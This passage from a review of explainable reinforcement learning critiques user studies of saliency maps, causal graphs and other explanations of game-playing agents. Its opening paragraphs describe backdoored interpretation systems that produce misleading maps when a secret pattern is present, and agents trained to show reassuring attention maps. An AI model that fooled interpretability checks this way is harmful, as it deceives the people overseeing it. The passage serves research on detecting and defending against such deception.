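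A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is *x₁* + 0.001 sin(10,000 *x₂*). The second input has practically no influence, because it can never change the output by more than 0.002. But at *x₂* = 0 the gradient is 10 for the second input and 1 for the first, so a gradient map would show the second as ten times more important. Replacing each input with a clearly different value would expose the error in this case.

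Whoever trains the network can also build in the deception. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) trained a classifier that performed normally and had normal maps until a picture contained a secret pattern. The map then highlighted the edge of the picture, where the object is unlikely to be. Huai and colleagues extended both kinds of attack to reinforcement learning in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (2020). As a partial defence against the noise, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained a network on pictures altered to distort its maps, which made the maps considerably harder to distort.

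An opponent in a game can normally influence what the agent observes only by moving, so it can't add noise to those observations. A developer who wants an agent to look safe has much more access to it, and could train it to produce reassuring attention maps. Anyone who doubts such a map can still test it by changing the parts of the observation it highlights and checking whether the agent's action changes.

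## Testing whether people understand the agent better

Even a manipulated saliency map can convince people, but experiments can show whether an explanation helps people predict what the agent will do or find its faults. Such experiments are fairly rare. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

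### What the experiments measure

Researchers most often show people a moment from a game and ask what the agent will do next. They may also ask people to name the agent's goal, find the cause of a failure, or describe how the agent decides. Researchers can check all these answers against the agent. They measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires, in which people typically rate statements from 1 to 5. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show users' opinions but not whether an explanation is useful in practice. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as debug an agent or work with one in a team.

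Predicting the next action is a poor test when the agent plays a mixed strategy, as in the two-gate game, because somebody who always answers "right" does as well as somebody who understands the attacker perfectly. A more informative question would be how the attacker's behaviour would change if the left gate became more valuable and both sides retrained. People who don't understand the guard's role are unlikely to expect the attacker to go left less often.

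Finding faults is closer to what a developer needs. In an experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to work out why an agent had run into trouble and build their answer from lists of objects and verbs. Judging by the percentages, 37 people received explanations and 33 did not.

| Change that caused the trouble | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
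|---|---|---|
| An essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The explanations helped, although most people still missed the cause in the hardest case. These faults came from changed objects, so the results don't show whether people could find a fault that only a new opponent would expose.

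### Satisfaction and trust without understanding

People who received explanations in that experiment were also more satisfied. This could be because they understood more, or simply because they had been given a reason. To separate these effects, researchers can use a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no new information. An example for the guard in FortAttack might be "The guard turned right because turning right was the best action available."

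In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 participants to choose the age at which people should claim their US state pension to collect the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages after each one. A third of the participants also received useful explanations, a third received placebic ones, and the rest received none. All participants then worked through ten new cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

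Participants rated the useful and the placebic explanations as equally satisfying, but those given the useful ones made significantly smaller errors in the test (*p* = 0.0025). The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations. The advantage of useful explanations over none is less certain, because it was significant for the bonus (*p* = 0.036) but not for the size of the errors (*p* = 0.073).

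The same group had earlier run a similar experiment with chess puzzles, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). A program recommended moves, and the researchers wrote explanations to teach two common tactics, forks and pins. Shymanski and colleagues reported that people who received useful explanations again did better in the test than those who received placebic ones. However, both experiments measured how well people learned a task, and a participant could learn to spot a fork without learning anything about how the program had chosen its move.

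Measuring trust has the same problem. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted a system that recommended healthy choices as much when it gave placebic explanations as when it gave real ones. Higher trust is also a good result only if the agent deserves it. An explanation that revealed KataGo's weakness against rings should make people trust the program less in positions that contain them.

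People can misjudge their own understanding too. Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify the goals of agents that played *Ms. Pac-Man*. They had trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing lives quickly. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, in random order. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

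| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with the description. Only 21 per cent of their "very confident" answers based on it were correct. They rated the forecast lowest, although it gave the second-best results.

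With 400 answers per explanation, guessing would usually get about 21 to 29 per cent right, so the results for the description and the saliency map are consistent with guessing. The forecast did better mainly because of the agent trained to lose lives, whose expected rewards were negative and therefore easy to recognise. Towers and colleagues did not test a group without explanations, so it is unclear how much people could have worked out from the picture of the game alone.

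### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

The largest experiment on causal explanations in a two-sided game is by Madumal and colleagues, who recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. The first group received explanations from the hand-drawn causal graph, and the second received more detailed versions of them. The third was told only which variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth received no explanations.

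Participants watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing and could ask why it took or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0, so the maximum was 16.

| Explanation | Average score | Difference from no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
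| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 (0.53 to 4.27) |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 (−0.20 to 3.53) |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 (−1.43 to 2.30) |
| None | 8.53 | – |

Hardly anyone answered "I don't know", and the averages barely changed when the researchers counted that answer as wrong. The causal group therefore got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations. The second group's score looks very poor because someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The causal group's improvement is real but modest, and the interval allows for anything from a quarter of an answer to two answers.

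The causal explanations also beat the relevant-variable ones by 1.97 points (*p* = 0.034), so the benefit didn't come just from receiving an explanation. It may still have come from learning about the game instead of the agent. The graph contains rules such as barracks producing soldiers, and anyone who knows the rules can guess what a sensible player will do. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between scores and previous experience of StarCraft II, which is weak evidence against this, although they note that their simplified version differs from the normal game.

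In the questionnaires, people rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own understanding, even though the causal group predicted better. So people can understand better without rating their understanding higher, and they can also rate it higher when it hasn't improved.

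None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly either. The abstract nevertheless states that causal explanations "perform better on these measures", referring to understanding, satisfaction and trust. The body of the paper is more careful and suggests that people may need more time with the agent to trust it, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

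### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, in a strategy game they built for the study. At each of 14 decision points, the agent controls a tank and must attack an object in one of four quadrants. It earns points for damaging enemies and loses them for damaging friends. The researchers made the saliency maps by altering properties of objects, such as changing a friend into an enemy. The reward bars showed the agent's estimates of the points it would gain or lose in each category. The agent adds up these estimates to choose an action, so the bars are faithful to at least the last step of its decision.

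The 124 participants were students who had not studied AI. About a quarter saw the maps, a quarter the bars, a quarter both and a quarter neither. They predicted each action before seeing the explanation for it, and at the end described how the agent made decisions.

People who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). Across all four groups, the bars had a clear effect (*p* = 0.012) and the maps had a weaker one (*p* = 0.086). However, the scoring favoured the bars, because a quarter of the marks depended on mentioning that the agent maximises its score, which is almost obvious to anyone looking at bars of predicted points.

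The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for hitting friends even when it was attacking enemies, because during training it had sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved during the session. At three points, people who had seen both displays did worst and those who had seen neither did best. One participant who saw both displays tried to weigh the tank's health, the type of object and the enemy's health, while one who saw neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

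Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned the treatments to whole sessions instead of individuals. People in the same session may have had other things in common, such as being free at the same time of day, so the *p*-values are probably somewhat too small.

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people recognise a bad agent. They showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout, one of which had learned to read the hint pixels at the top of the screen. Without maps, 11 students correctly chose the other agent as more robust. After watching the same videos with maps, 18 did. Two-thirds also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information.

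A strength of the design is that the researchers had planted the flaw and so knew the right answer. But all the students saw the videos without maps first, and no group watched them twice without maps. Some may have changed their minds because they watched a second time, or because being shown a map suggested that something was wrong. The hint pixels were also an easy case, since a bright patch on a part of the screen unrelated to the game looks suspicious to anyone.

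It is harder to infer an agent's goal from a map. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants who saw SARFA maps most often chose a wrong goal for each of the four agents. For the agent trained to lose lives, they most often answered that it wanted to eat dots (37 times out of 100). The map may have been accurate, but people and the network can use the same objects for different purposes. The poor result may also be due more to the question than to the method, since SARFA is designed to explain a single action and club players solved more chess puzzles with its maps.

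An easier task is to match saliency maps to scenes. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched clips of *Pac-Man* and were able to judge whether saliency maps came from the clip they had just seen. But someone could do this by comparing the positions of the objects, without understanding why the agent moved as it did.

### Eight experts and sixteen answers

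Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing an attribution method with a causal one. They tested their causal graphs by asking eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years' practice, to predict what would happen next in positions from MicroRTS. The players had the local causal graph for the position in one condition and SHAP values, which use the Shapley value to divide a prediction among the inputs, in the other. They got 8 of 8 answers right with the graphs and 4 of 8 with SHAP.

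Every player took part in both conditions (a crossover design), so differences in skill between two groups could not affect the result, but several other differences remained.

- **Access to earlier positions.** With SHAP, players could go back through the game. With the causal graph, they couldn't. The comparison is therefore between two packages, and the extra information could have helped or distracted them.
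- **The questions.** Each player answered different questions in the two conditions. Unless every question appeared equally often with each kind of explanation, one set may simply have been easier.
- **Practice.** Before the test, all the players had studied a global causal graph and compared it with their own ideas about the game. They had no such introduction to SHAP. Those who used the local graphs first may also have remembered something useful for the SHAP questions.

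Some questions also suited the causal graphs. One asked which type of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The graph has arrows from enemy heavy units to other units, so a player could look for the answer there. The question therefore tests whether people can read the graph better than it tests whether they understand the agent.

These results alone don't show that the graph works better than SHAP. If each player answered one question per condition, four players were right only with the graph and none was right only with SHAP. Even if the two were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four did better with the same one. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it was too small for statistical comparisons.

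The players gave the local graphs average ratings between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust. They gave the highest rating to the statement that the explanations were consistent with the agent's strategies, though they had little means of checking this. One player was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that heavy and ranged units reduced each other, but accepted it as clear and valid after the experimenter explained it as a trade-off in production. Since such a pair can disappear under a stricter statistical threshold, even an expert's agreement is weak evidence that the arrows are right.

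### Ratings of driving explanations

CEMA explains a self-driving car's behaviour by simulating what other drivers might have done. Its human evaluation measured only participants' opinions. Gyevnar and colleagues first asked people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words and had others rate these explanations. For each scenario, they then mixed five of CEMA's explanations with the 25 best-rated human ones, and participants rated ten of the 30, chosen at random.

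CEMA's explanations did at least as well as these human ones. The comparison is demanding, but less so than it seems. Some of the human explanations probably ranked among the best because their raters were generous, and such explanations tend to score lower with new raters. Nobody had to predict what the car would do, so the result doesn't show that CEMA's explanations improve understanding.

AXIS, the system in which a language model queries the simulator, has no results from human participants. Gyevnár and colleagues instead gave questionnaires designed for people to another language model. This model often rated explanations lower for leaving out exact times or distances, details that people may consider unnecessary. Its ratings are therefore a doubtful substitute for people's opinions of the explanations, let alone for a test of their understanding.

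### Controls and opponents

The table compares five of the experiments that tested people's understanding of a game-playing agent.

| Game | People | Comparison | Agent's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 120 | No explanation, and a simpler one | Built-in bot |
| Purpose-built strategy game | 124 | No explanation | Programmed enemies |
| Breakout | 31 | Same people before they saw the maps | None |
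| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 100 | Other explanations | Programmed ghosts |
| MicroRTS | 8 | SHAP values and access to earlier positions | Scripted bot |

The StarCraft II experiment had the fairest control, because one group received a different explanation in a similar format. The experiment with the purpose-built game also had a proper control group that received no explanations, except that participants were assigned to groups by session. None of the five experiments included placebic explanations.

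People in these experiments never had to predict how the agent would play against an opponent they hadn't already seen it face. Half of the StarCraft II clips showed behaviour new to the participants, who did slightly worse on those, but the opponent was the same bot. This is a serious gap for agents trained by self-play. Someone who had learned to predict the simulated runner's behaviour against ordinary blockers would have been badly wrong about its behaviour against the blocker that lay on the ground. The video explanation that worked best in *Ms. Pac-Man* could have the same weakness, because it shows how the agent behaved in training.

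None of them compared attention weights with a causal explanation either. SHAP values and saliency maps measure the influence of inputs in other ways, and the reward bars are not a causal model of the game.

FortAttack would suit such a comparison. All participants would watch the same games, including the decoy. One group would also see the rings that represent the guard's attention weights, and another would see a replay of the position without the charge. A third group would receive a placebic explanation, and a fourth would receive none. Everyone would then predict whether the guards could stop a newly trained team of attackers, and researchers would check the predictions by running those games in the simulator.

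The experiment would need far more than eight people. The intervals reported in the StarCraft II study imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The difference between two useful explanations is probably smaller than the difference between a useful explanation and none. Researchers would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 points, which is half the effect in that study.

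In a competitive game, researchers could also let people play against the agent. The Go expert who learned to beat KataGo by studying the adversary's games showed an understanding of its weakness that a questionnaire could not have measured. Researchers could test how much an explanation helps people exploit an agent's faults by adding a control group that studies ordinary games for the same length of time.
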